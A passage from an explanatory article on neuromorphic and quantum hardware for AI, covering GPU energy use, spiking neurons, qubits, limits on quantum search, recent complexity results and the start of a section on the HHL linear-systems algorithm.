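# Neuromorphic and Quantum Hardware for Advanced AI: What Each Offers and the Obstacles to Using Them with Supercomputers

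## How spiking chips, quantum computers and supercomputers work

Neuromorphic chips and quantum computers work on different principles from the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip on which almost all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs. A neuromorphic chip computes with artificial neurons that send one another brief pulses, or spikes, roughly as nerve cells do. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, whose probabilities combine by different rules from those of everyday objects. All other computers, including neuromorphic chips, are called classical. Researchers study both neuromorphic and quantum machines for use alongside GPUs in data centres and supercomputers. *What is neuromorphic computing?*, an IBM explainer by Caballar and Stryker, lists neuromorphic computing among the possible building blocks of artificial superintelligence. Most discussions focus on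 a nearer goal, general AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above.

### What GPUs do for AI, and where the energy goes

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers over many passes through example data. Inference runs the finished network on a new input. Search means producing many candidate answers, moves or designs and keeping those that pass a test, and where a neural network proposes or scores the candidates, search amounts to inference many times over. Nearly all of this work consists of one operation. A unit in an ordinary network multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function f:

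yⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Computing the outputs of thousands of such units together is a matrix multiplication, which a GPU carries out in parallel on thousands of small arithmetic circuits. In timings from *LUT-GEMM* (2022), matrix multiplication took at least 75% of the processing time in language models with 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. GPUs still bring in about 80% of AI chip revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

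A language model answers in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass, at a speed limited by the GPU's arithmetic. It then writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, the GPU must read the weights from memory again, along with a growing record of the text so far called the key-value cache, so its arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for data. Patel and Singh calculate that in a model built like GPT-3, the cache for 128,000 tokens would fill 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the weights.

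Moving the data also costs energy. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, estimate the consumption of a GPU by counting each kind of event Nᵢ, multiplying by its energy price eᵢ, and adding the static power that the chip draws whether or not it is busy, over the running time T:

E = Σᵢ Nᵢeᵢ + P_static × T

Nvidia's A100 GPU uses an estimated 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit matrix operation and 104.88 picojoules to fetch each byte from its main memory. A 16-bit number fills two bytes, so fetching it takes about 300 times as much energy as one operation on it. Newer manufacturing has not closed this gap. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), the energy used for arithmetic fell to about a third between the 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre generations of chips, while one access to ordinary off-chip memory stayed at 1,300 picojoules.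 The stacked memory on AI chips uses less, at 250 to 450 picojoules per access.

Memory doesn't always take most of the energy, because a GPU can reuse a number many times once it has fetched it. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that arithmetic uses the most energy for short and moderate replies, and that memory traffic catches up as the reply grows, since generating each new token requires reading stored data about all the earlier ones. Its estimates came within 5% to 27% of measured totals. But its formula assumes six operations per parameter per token, the usual figure for training, while inference needs about two, so it probably overstates the share of arithmetic. By contrast, *AMMA* (2026) reports a measurement in which an H100, the A100's successor, used only 5% of its arithmetic capacity while handling a long context for a 235-billion-parameter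 model, yet drew 693 of its permitted 700 watts. Static power accounted for 125 watts and the memory for less than 200. Most of the rest, about 370 watts, went to the chip's internal network, cache and control logic.

### The spiking neuron

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware* (Schuman, Potok and colleagues, 2017) gives low power as by far the most common reason for building them, and describes them as highly connected, parallel machines that keep memory and processing in the same place. This design avoids the von Neumann bottleneck, the limited rate at which data can move between a conventional computer's processor and its separate memory.

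Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks. In the ordinary network above, each unit puts out a number every time the network runs. A spiking unit keeps a running total over time and stays silent until that total is high enough. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which *Integer-State Dynamics of Quantized Spiking Neural Networks for Efficient Hardware Acceleration* (2026) gives in a form that suits digital chips:

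V(t+1) = αV(t) + Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ(t)

V is the neuron's membrane potential, the running total. Sⱼ(t) is 1 if input neuron j spiked at step t and 0 if it did not, and wⱼ is the weight of the synapse, the connection from that input. The factor α, between 0 and 1, makes the total leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes. V then drops to zero in some versions, as in *An Unsupervised STDP-based Spiking Neural Network Inspired By Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (2022), and drops by the value of the threshold in others.

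The leak comes from the physics of a real membrane, which loses charge at a rate proportional to the charge it holds, with a time constant τ. *Robust and accelerated single-spike spiking neural network training* (2022) uses this to derive a decay factor of exp(−Δt/τ) for a step of length Δt. With one-millisecond steps, a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a time constant of about 9.5 milliseconds.

For example, a neuron might have α = 0.9, a threshold of 1, and two inputs, A with weight 0.5 and B with weight 0.4. Its membrane potential starts at zero.

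| Step | Input that spikes | New potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | silent |
| 2 | B | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.85 | silent |
| 3 | A | 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.265 | spike, then reset to 0 |

Timing matters here, unlike in the ordinary unit. If five steps without spikes had separated B's spike from A's second one, the 0.85 would have leaked to about 0.45, A's spike would have raised it only to 0.95, and the neuron would not have fired.

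### Event-driven work and local memory

Because a spike is either present or absent, the neuron just adds the weight and never multiplies an input by it. Engineers usually measure neuromorphic computation in synaptic operations. One operation is the work of one spike crossing one synapse. The example took three synaptic operations, whereas an ordinary unit with two inputs, run three times, would have done six multiplications and six additions, including those for inputs of zero. The saving grows as the neurons spike less often, and it disappears if they spike all the time.

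Event-driven hardware works only when a signal arrives. Caballar and Stryker describe the ideal, in which only the part of the network handling spikes draws power. Real chips fall short of this because their circuits leak current while idle and many digital designs update every neuron's potential at every step. Communication is also sparse, and *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called address event representation, in which a spike travels across the chip as a neuron's address instead of a stream of numbers.

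A digital neuromorphic chip is a grid of small cores, each with a simple processor and its own block of memory, so the weights sit next to the circuits that use them. The processor runs far faster than the neurons it imitates, so it can update hundreds of them in turn within a millisecond. The neurons can't take turns using the same memory, because each one's weights and potential must remain stored. Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu (2026) therefore argue in *Memory Wall is not gone* that the old bottleneck has come back in another form. Memory now covers more than 80% of the area of recent chips. Small memories use very little energy per access but take up a lot of silicon per bit, while large ones are denser but use more energy per read, so designers must trade chip area against energy use.

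Chips also leave much of that memory empty or use it for things other than weights. Cores come in fixed sizes that seldom match the layers of a network, and the neurons' potentials also take up memory. Yousefzadeh and colleagues calculated the share of memory that held useful weights in four published cases. It was 0.5% on IBM's TrueNorth, 0.9% on Intel's Loihi and just under 30% on the two best chips. These shares may be higher than usual, because developers often tailor their test networks to the hardware. The Loihi case used 16 chips, with four billion bits of memory in total, for an image-recognition network of four million parameters. At that capacity, a language model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each would fill more than 2,000 chips even if every bit were used. Keeping a large model in local memory therefore takes a very large number of chips, and data must again travel between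 them.

### Digital and analog designs

In a digital chip, the potential and the weights are binary numbers, and the update rule is a short calculation. An analog chip does this calculation through the physical behavior of its circuits. A capacitor holds the potential as charge, the charge leaks away, and currents that meet on a wire add up without extra circuitry. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) reports that analog circuits need far fewer transistors than digital ones to imitate some properties of nerve cells.

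Many analog designs use the memristor, a component with an adjustable resistance that persists when the power is off. Memristors sit at the crossings of a grid of wires, one for each synapse. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs. Each memristor passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance (the inverse of its resistance), and each column wire adds up the currents. If two memristors on a column have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the column carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes. The circuit multiplies and adds without fetching data from memory, and a full grid does an entire matrix multiplication at once.

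The difficulty with analog circuits is precision, because noise builds up from one stage to the next, whereas digital circuits restore every signal to 0 or 1 at each stage. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, lists this among the drawbacks of analog computing, together with variation between transistors that are meant to be identical and slow programming, in which a machine must read and adjust each weight repeatedly until it is right. Mead was writing about weights stored as charge on transistors, but memristors have similar problems and may also respond differently from one cycle to the next. Yousefzadeh and colleagues note that separate circuits at the edge of the grid still add each column's total to a neuron's potential, which limits the saving.

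### From Mead to TrueNorth

Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, gave neuromorphic computing its name. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead explained why a digital operation used about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. He attributed a factor of about 100 to charging the wires that carry signals and a factor of about 10,000 to using that many transistors for one operation. He proposed keeping data local and using the transistor's own physics to compute, since the current through a transistor varies with voltage along much the same exponential curve as the current through a nerve membrane. His main example was Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, an analog chip in which each light sensor connects through resistors to six neighbours. Each point outputs the difference between the light there and a weighted average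 of the light around it, so edges stand out and even illumination fades.

The word "neuromorphic" later spread to purely digital machines that simulate spiking neurons, as *Introducing "Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering"* (2021) explains. IBM's TrueNorth is the best-known example. A team under Dharmendra Modha at IBM's Almaden laboratory presented a single "neurosynaptic core" in 2011. The team then shrank the core and put 4,096 copies on one chip, with $53.5 million from the US defence research agency DARPA, as Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* reported. Each core simulates 256 neurons with a 256-by-256 grid of synapses, which gives the chip a million neurons and 256 million synapses. It used 63 milliwatts in a test with live video, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014).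 Researchers trained TrueNorth's networks on conventional computers and copied the weights to the chip, which did no learning itself.

Kudithipudi and colleagues warn that the features of neuromorphic chips offer no "magical solution" and that designers could achieve the same savings without modeling chips on the brain. Designers have already done this to some extent. Mead notes that Cerebras's AI chips skip zeros and multiply only when both numbers have arrived.

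### Qubits

Neuromorphic hardware changes the resources that computing uses, while quantum hardware changes the number of steps that some problems take. The basic unit of quantum hardware is the qubit, which engineers can make from a superconducting circuit, a trapped ion or several other physical systems. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit's state is a combination of the two, called a superposition, which physicists write as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b, called amplitudes, may be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. Measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². It destroys the superposition and leaves the qubit in the state matching the result.

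Applying the same operation twice to one qubit shows how it differs from a coin. The operation, called the Hadamard gate, turns |0⟩ into 0.707|0⟩ + 0.707|1⟩ and |1⟩ into 0.707|0⟩ − 0.707|1⟩. If the qubit starts in |0⟩ and is measured after one gate, the result is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the gate is applied again before any measurement, there are two routes to 0, each with amplitude 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, and they add up to 1. There are also two routes to 1, but their amplitudes are +0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel. The result is always 0, whereas a coin tossed twice is still random. This reinforcing and cancelling is called interference. Quantum algorithms, such as Grover's algorithm for searching a list, consist largely of arranging interference so that wrong answers cancel.

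To entangle two qubits that both start at 0, a quantum computer applies the Hadamard gate to the first, then a gate that flips the second whenever the first is 1. The pair ends in the state 0.707|00⟩ + 0.707|11⟩. Measurement gives 00 half the time and 11 the other half, so the two results always match. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* that a pair of matching socks in two separate boxes would behave the same way. The quantum difference appears when the people holding the two qubits can also choose to measure them along other directions. John Bell proved that properties fixed in advance, like the colour of a sock, cannot then reproduce all the results.

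Describing n entangled qubits generally takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need about 17 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which fits on one large GPU, while 50 need about 18 million gigabytes. But a measurement of n qubits returns only n bits, and Holevo's theorem rules out reliably retrieving much more, so it is misleading to think of a quantum computer as a vast store or as a machine that tries every answer at once. Huang and colleagues describe tasks for which a compact quantum state can replace exponentially many bits, and others, such as comparing two long lists of numbers, for which a clever classical method does as well. Any speedup depends on the problem having a structure that an algorithm can exploit through interference.

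### Gate-based machines, annealers and errors

A gate-based quantum computer applies a programmed sequence of gates like those above, and with enough good qubits it could run any quantum algorithm. A quantum annealer is a more specialised machine. The user expresses a problem as an energy, in which each qubit i ends with a value sᵢ of +1 or −1:

E = Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The settings hᵢ bias individual qubits toward one value or the other, and the settings Jᵢⱼ bias linked pairs toward equal or opposite values. In a triangle of three qubits with every hᵢ equal to 0 and every Jᵢⱼ equal to 1, each pair has lower energy when its qubits differ, but the three pairs cannot all differ at once. The lowest possible energy is −1, and six of the eight combinations of qubit values reach it. Many scheduling and routing problems have this form, with thousands of variables.

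The annealer begins with a strong field that holds every qubit in an equal superposition. It then weakens the field while strengthening the links between qubits. If the change is slow enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they finish in a state of lowest energy. Real machines run above absolute zero and in limited time, so they often finish a little above the lowest energy. Users therefore run them thousands of times and keep the best result. Some researchers want the spread of low-energy states as samples for training certain neural networks. The Canadian company D-Wave has sold annealers since 2011. Its machines have far more qubits than gate-based ones, but the counts are not comparable because an annealer of this type cannot run a general quantum program.

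Errors are the main obstacle for gate-based quantum computers. Stray heat, radiation and imperfect control pulses disturb the qubits. If each gate fails once in a thousand times, a program of 1,000 gates runs without a fault 37% of the time, and a program of 10,000 gates does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Many of the algorithms with proven advantages need millions or billions of gates. Engineers cannot protect the data by copying it because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and they cannot check it directly because measuring it would destroy it.

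Error correction gets around both problems by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones. In the simplest code, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The machine measures only whether the first and second qubits agree and whether the second and third agree. If neither pair agrees, the middle qubit has flipped. The measurements reveal nothing about a or b. The code fails only when two of the three qubits flip together, so an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a million. Practical codes must also catch errors in the sign between amplitudes, which takes many more qubits. A larger code helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, roughly 1% for the most studied code. The machine repeats the checks throughout the computation, and a classical program called the decoder must work out which errors have occurred quickly enough to keep up. A large quantum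 computer will therefore always need fast ordinary computers beside it.

### Supercomputers

A supercomputer is thousands of servers, or nodes, that work together on one problem. In those used for AI, each node has one or two ordinary processors and usually four to eight GPUs. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 9,000 nodes with four GPUs each. A special network carries short messages between nodes in a few microseconds. All the nodes share one file system, which spreads each large file over many disks so that thousands of processes can use it at once. To run a job, users specify how many nodes it needs and for how long, and a program called the scheduler holds it in a queue until that many nodes are free.

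The network matters because large models do not fit on one GPU. Karfakis and colleagues list several ways to divide the work, in which each GPU takes different training examples, a slice of every matrix, a group of layers, or some of the specialised sub-networks known as experts. With all of these methods, the GPUs must stop to exchange results, often several times in one step, and the whole group waits for its slowest member. A device that takes milliseconds to respond could hold up thousands of GPUs if they had to wait for it at each exchange, but the delay would not matter in a job that uses the device once an hour. Power is another limit. Ding, Antepara and colleagues write in *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput* that the largest systems are now limited more by their power supply than by the speed of their chips, which is one reason computing centres are interested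 in hardware that may use less power.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about what these machines could do for AI rest on different kinds of evidence. A proof about a quantum algorithm holds for any future machine, but it usually counts only one resource, such as the number of times the algorithm reads the input. Many proofs also assume that no fast classical method exists, and Huang and colleagues describe several celebrated speedups that shrank when somebody found one. Calculations of energy use are only as reliable as their assumptions. Measurements on a device are reliable for that device and task, compared with the rival the experimenters chose. An installed system shows that a computing centre can keep the machine running beside its GPUs, but not that users benefit. Forecasts are judgements about machines that nobody has built.

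## Proofs about quantum search

Many hard problems can be solved by trying candidates until one passes a test. In 1996 Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, published a quantum algorithm that finds the right candidate with far fewer tests than any classical method. Later proofs showed that no quantum algorithm can do better when the problem has no structure to exploit. These proofs count queries, or individual looks at the input. In a search, each query tests one candidate.

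### How Grover's algorithm works

Suppose that exactly one of N candidates passes the test. A classical computer can only test them one by one, which takes about N/2 tests on average and about N at worst. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N. It works as follows:

1. The quantum computer puts all the candidates into an equal superposition, so each has an amplitude of 1/√N.
2. It runs the test on the whole superposition, as a circuit that flips the sign of the right candidate's amplitude and leaves the others alone. This is one query.
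3. It replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times and then measures.

The sign flip alone would not change the measurement probabilities, because squaring an amplitude removes its sign. Step 3 turns the difference in sign into a difference in size. With eight candidates, every amplitude starts at 0.354. After the flip the average is 0.265, so step 3 lowers the amplitude of each of the seven wrong candidates to 2 × 0.265 − 0.354 = 0.177 and raises that of the right one to 2 × 0.265 + 0.354 = 0.884.

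| Rounds | Amplitude of the right candidate | Amplitude of each wrong one | Chance of measuring the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33% |

The third round lowers the chance of measuring the right answer because it turns the state past that answer. Each round turns the state by the same angle, about 2/√N radians for N candidates. The state starts almost at a right angle (π/2 radians) to the answer, so it gets there after about (π/2) ÷ (2/√N) = (π/4)√N rounds, which is 2.2 rounds for eight candidates. If M candidates pass the test, the number of rounds falls to about (π/4)√(N/M).

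Grover's algorithm suits searches in which a short program can test any candidate, such as guessing an encryption key. Although people often describe it as searching a database, copying N stored records into a quantum computer would take about N steps and cancel the speedup.

### Why no quantum algorithm does better

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1997), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that every quantum search of this kind needs a number of queries proportional to √N. Their argument compares two runs of the same algorithm, one in which no candidate passes and one in which a particular candidate x does. If the algorithm works, the two runs must end in clearly different states. Only queries to x can increase the distance between the states, and each query increases it by at most twice the algorithm's amplitude on x at that moment.

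At each query the squared amplitudes on all the candidates add up to 1, so over T queries they add up to T. At least one of the N candidates accounts for T/N or less of this total. The amplitudes on that candidate, added over all T queries, are at most √T × √(T/N) = T/√N. The two runs are therefore never more than 2T/√N apart. If the algorithm needs a distance of c to tell them apart reliably, T must be at least c√N/2.

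Christof Zalka proved in *Grover's Quantum Searching Algorithm Is Optimal* (1999) that even the factor π/4 is the best possible. These results apply only to algorithms that get all their information about the candidates by testing them. An algorithm that uses other information about the problem may need far fewer steps, on a quantum or classical computer.

### When the gain would pay off

Counting queries leaves out how long each one takes. Suppose a classical chip tests 10⁹ candidates a second and a quantum computer takes 10 milliseconds per test. With N = 10¹², the chip tests every candidate in 1,000 seconds. The quantum computer needs about 785,000 tests, which take 2.2 hours. Its advantage grows with N, so it eventually catches up. For a quantum test of τ seconds and a classical rate of R tests per second, the two times are equal when

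N/R = (π/4) τ √N

which gives a break-even size of N = (πτR/4)² and a running time of (πτ/4)² R. The running time grows in proportion to the classical rival's speed, and with the square of the time that the quantum computer takes per test.

| Quantum time per test | Classical rival | Break-even N | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 chip | 6 × 10¹³ | 17 hours |
| 10 ms | 10,000 chips | 6 × 10²¹ | 20 years |
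| 1 ms | 1 chip | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10 minutes |
| 1 ms | 10,000 chips | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 71 days |

These figures assume that the chips test every candidate. On average they would find the answer halfway through, which would double the running times.

Ten milliseconds per test is a favourable assumption for the quantum computer. On superconducting hardware, one error-corrected gate may take around 10 microseconds, so 10 milliseconds allows about 1,000 gates in sequence, and real tests often need more. *Applying Grover's Algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2016) presents circuits for finding a 128-bit key of the AES encryption standard, which need about 3,000 logical qubits and around 10²⁶ gates. Even if each test took only a microsecond, the search would last about 460,000 years.

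Adding quantum computers speeds up a search much less than adding classical chips does. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the candidates, each still needs (π/4)√(N/100) tests, so the search finishes only 10 times sooner. With 100 times as many classical chips, it would finish 100 times sooner. The quantum gain is smaller because the amplitude of the right answer builds up over one long run, and many short runs lose most of that build-up. Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the work does better. The 20-year search in the table would take 100 quantum computers about two years.

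Published resource estimates support this. In *Compilation of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization*, Sanders, Berry and colleagues (2020) studied problems of finding a low-energy arrangement of linked bits, like the triangle of qubits in the previous section but much larger. They assumed an exact quadratic speedup, meaning the quantum algorithm needs only about the square root of the classical number of steps. Even so, they estimated that a quantum computer would need roughly a day and a million physical qubits to solve what an ordinary processor solves in about four minutes.

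In *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021) concluded that quadratic speedups would not give early error-corrected quantum computers an advantage over classical ones, even if the machines' gates ran more than ten times faster than expected. They found that fourth-power speedups looked much more practical. In the example above, a quantum computer that needed only N^(1/4) tests would overtake the 10,000 chips after 46 seconds.

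Grover's algorithm could in principle also speed up search with an AI model. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a classical system needs about 1/p attempts. A generalisation of Grover's algorithm, called amplitude amplification, needs about (π/4)/√p. But the quantum computer would have to run the model in superposition on every attempt. If each weight took only one logical gate, and the gates ran one after another at 10 microseconds each, a single pass through a model with a billion weights would take 2.8 hours, compared with milliseconds on a GPU.

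### How large a speedup can be without a promise

Since a fourth-power speedup would change the calculation so much, it matters which problems could have one. Some limits are known for total functions, which are yes/no questions with an answer for every possible input, such as "Does this list contain a 1?" A partial function has an answer only for inputs with a guaranteed property, called a promise.

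*Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* (Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, 1998) proved that if a quantum algorithm computes a total function with T queries, some classical algorithm computes it with at most a constant times T⁶ queries. *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* (Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) lowered the exponent to four. It can't go lower, because *Separations in Query Complexity Based on Pointer Functions* (Ambainis, Balodis and colleagues, 2016) had already constructed functions for which the classical query count is the fourth power of the quantum count, apart from logarithmic factors. Those functions were designed to make this gap large and have no practical use.

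Beals and colleagues described the amplitudes of a quantum algorithm as polynomials in the bits of its input. Each query raises the degree of these polynomials by at most one, so after T queries their degree is at most T. The probability of answering yes is a sum of the squared magnitudes of amplitudes, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. Known limits on what low-degree polynomials can do therefore limit what a quantum algorithm can compute with T queries.

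### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The fourth-power bound doesn't apply to partial functions, some of which have exponential speedups. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that such speedups disappear on typical inputs. Their conjecture concerns a bounded polynomial, one whose value stays between 0 and 1 for every input of n bits. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. They conjectured that if the polynomial has low degree and varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence.

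The average of 100 bits, for example, is a polynomial of degree 1. Flipping any bit changes it by 1/100, so every influence is only 1/10,000, but its variance over random inputs is also small, at 1/400. If every bit has little influence on a low-degree polynomial, the polynomial's variance must be small.

The conjecture stayed open for 18 years. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson (2019) described a 19-page proof that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had just posted, but that proof turned out to be flawed. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (November 2026) proved that a polynomial of degree at most d and variance at least ε has an input bit whose influence is at least (ε/d)⁷.

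According to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the argument and wrote an explanation for other researchers. The proof checker Lean has also verified the proof. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) proves the same result differently, using a theorem about partial functions.

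Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown how such a result lets a classical computer imitate a quantum one. The classical algorithm looks up the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial for the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes, and repeats. The influences of all the bits add up to at most d, and each look-up reduces this total, on average, by the influence of the bit looked up. After a limited number of look-ups, the remaining polynomial is nearly constant on most inputs, and the classical algorithm uses its average as the estimate of the probability.

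The theorem therefore applies to yes/no questions about long strings of random bits. If a quantum algorithm answers such a question with T queries, a classical algorithm can closely estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes on most strings, using a number of queries polynomial in T. This rules out an exponential saving in queries on typical unstructured inputs. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Turturean called it a negative result that frees researchers to stop pursuing that approach.

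Polynomial speedups, including Grover's, remain possible under the theorem, and the proved exponents are large enough to allow ones well beyond quadratic. The theorem also concerns random strings, which are only one kind of input. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), which appeared two months before the proof, links the conjecture to versions for other natural distributions, including biased bits. Finally, the theorem covers only yes/no questions. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (Yamakawa and Zhandry, 2022) describes a task with a long answer that anyone can check, for which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries to a random function than a classical computer does.

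The theorem allows exponential speedups on the rare inputs that have a suitable structure. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers depends on such a structure. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on when divided by 15, repeating every four steps. Half of four is the exponent in 2² − 1 = 3 and 2² + 1 = 5, which are the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the repeating pattern is far too long for a classical computer to find by listing it, but a quantum computer can use interference to find the pattern's length. A random list almost never repeats in this way, so the theorem does not limit Shor's algorithm.

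Quantum algorithms for structured problems are still improving. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced one for some of the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum encryption standards. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, it is faster than earlier algorithms only for keys much larger than any in use. For real key sizes it is still much slower than existing methods.

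The theorem also does not settle whether quantum computers have an exponential advantage on ordinary problems, where the input is a short description and computing time matters. Blanc and colleagues explain that this question now has nearly the same status whether or not quantum and classical computers can both consult a huge table of random bits. Nobody has proved the answer in either case, although most experts expect quantum computers to have the advantage.

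### A faster classical algorithm for 3SAT

Grover's algorithm is often proposed for problems such as 3SAT, in which the task is to set n on/off switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule involves at most three switches, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". Many planning, scheduling and verification problems can be written this way. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would find one that satisfies every rule in about 2^(n/2) tests.

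Classical computers can use the rules of a 3SAT problem to avoid trying every setting of its n variables. Even before 2026, the best classical algorithm took about 1.31ⁿ steps, fewer than the 1.41ⁿ of a plain Grover search. Amplitude amplification can reduce that algorithm's running time to about 1.14ⁿ steps, but both running times are still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every classical algorithm for 3SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero.

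On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic announced a refutation by its own model the same day. OpenAI published its paper and a Lean proof on GitHub, as UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reported. The paper's algorithm counts the good settings in at most

2^(C n log log n / √(log n))

steps, for some constant C and apart from smaller factors. If the number of rules per switch is limited, the log log n drops out and the exponent becomes proportional to n/√(log n). In both cases the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement that Lean had verified and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

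The paper gives two methods, and *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of them with a small example. Three switches must obey two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", and five of the eight settings do. The rules share switch 2, so the problem does not split into separate parts. The algorithm changes the second rule so that it depends on a mixture of switches 2 and 3, set by a parameter T. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, and the problem splits into one part with three good settings and another with one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The line's slope is −2, so going back to T = 0 gives the true count, 5. With many switches the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm reconstructs it from values at several points where the problem almost splits.

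The algorithm has no practical use at present because the savings appear only on enormous inputs. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if C were 1, the bound would drop below Grover's 2^(n/2) only beyond about 10³² switches. The constants in OpenAI's proof are much worse, and Szeider found that the proof's sharper method tries every setting for any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules.

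In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method so that, in the most favourable case, it would overtake the best known algorithms at about 2⁴²⁰ rules. He also proved that no algorithm built on the same grid design can bring a gain on general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Faster versions will therefore need a new idea as well as better constants.

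The result matters more for theory, since hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that certain problems have no fast algorithm. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of these conclusions still hold in a slightly weaker form. They replace the hypothesis with an older one from 1990, equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n.

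In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expects no immediate consequences for most people and no present threat to security, though future extensions might require stronger encryption. The lower bound for unstructured search is also unaffected, because the new algorithms gain their advantage by reading the problem's rules. But the proof that Grover's algorithm is the best possible way to test candidates does not show that testing candidates is the best way to solve a problem.

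## Proofs about quantum machine learning

Much of machine learning is linear algebra, and quantum computers can do some linear algebra in exponentially fewer steps than any known classical method. But the proofs assume that the data are already in the machine in a convenient form and that the user wants only a small part of the answer. Since 2009 researchers have been working out which speedups remain when those assumptions fail.

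### The linear-systems algorithm

Fitting a formula to data often means solving a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is an N × N matrix of known numbers, b is a list of N known numbers and x is a list of N unknowns. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd presented a quantum algorithm for this task, known as HHL, in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008; journal version 2009).

A suitable matrix has special directions, called eigenvectors, that it stretches without turning. The amount of stretch is the eigenvalue, λ. Solving the system means splitting b into pieces along the eigenvectors and dividing each piece by its λ. HHL does this in four steps:

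1. The quantum computer loads b into about log₂N qubits, with the entries of b as the amplitudes.
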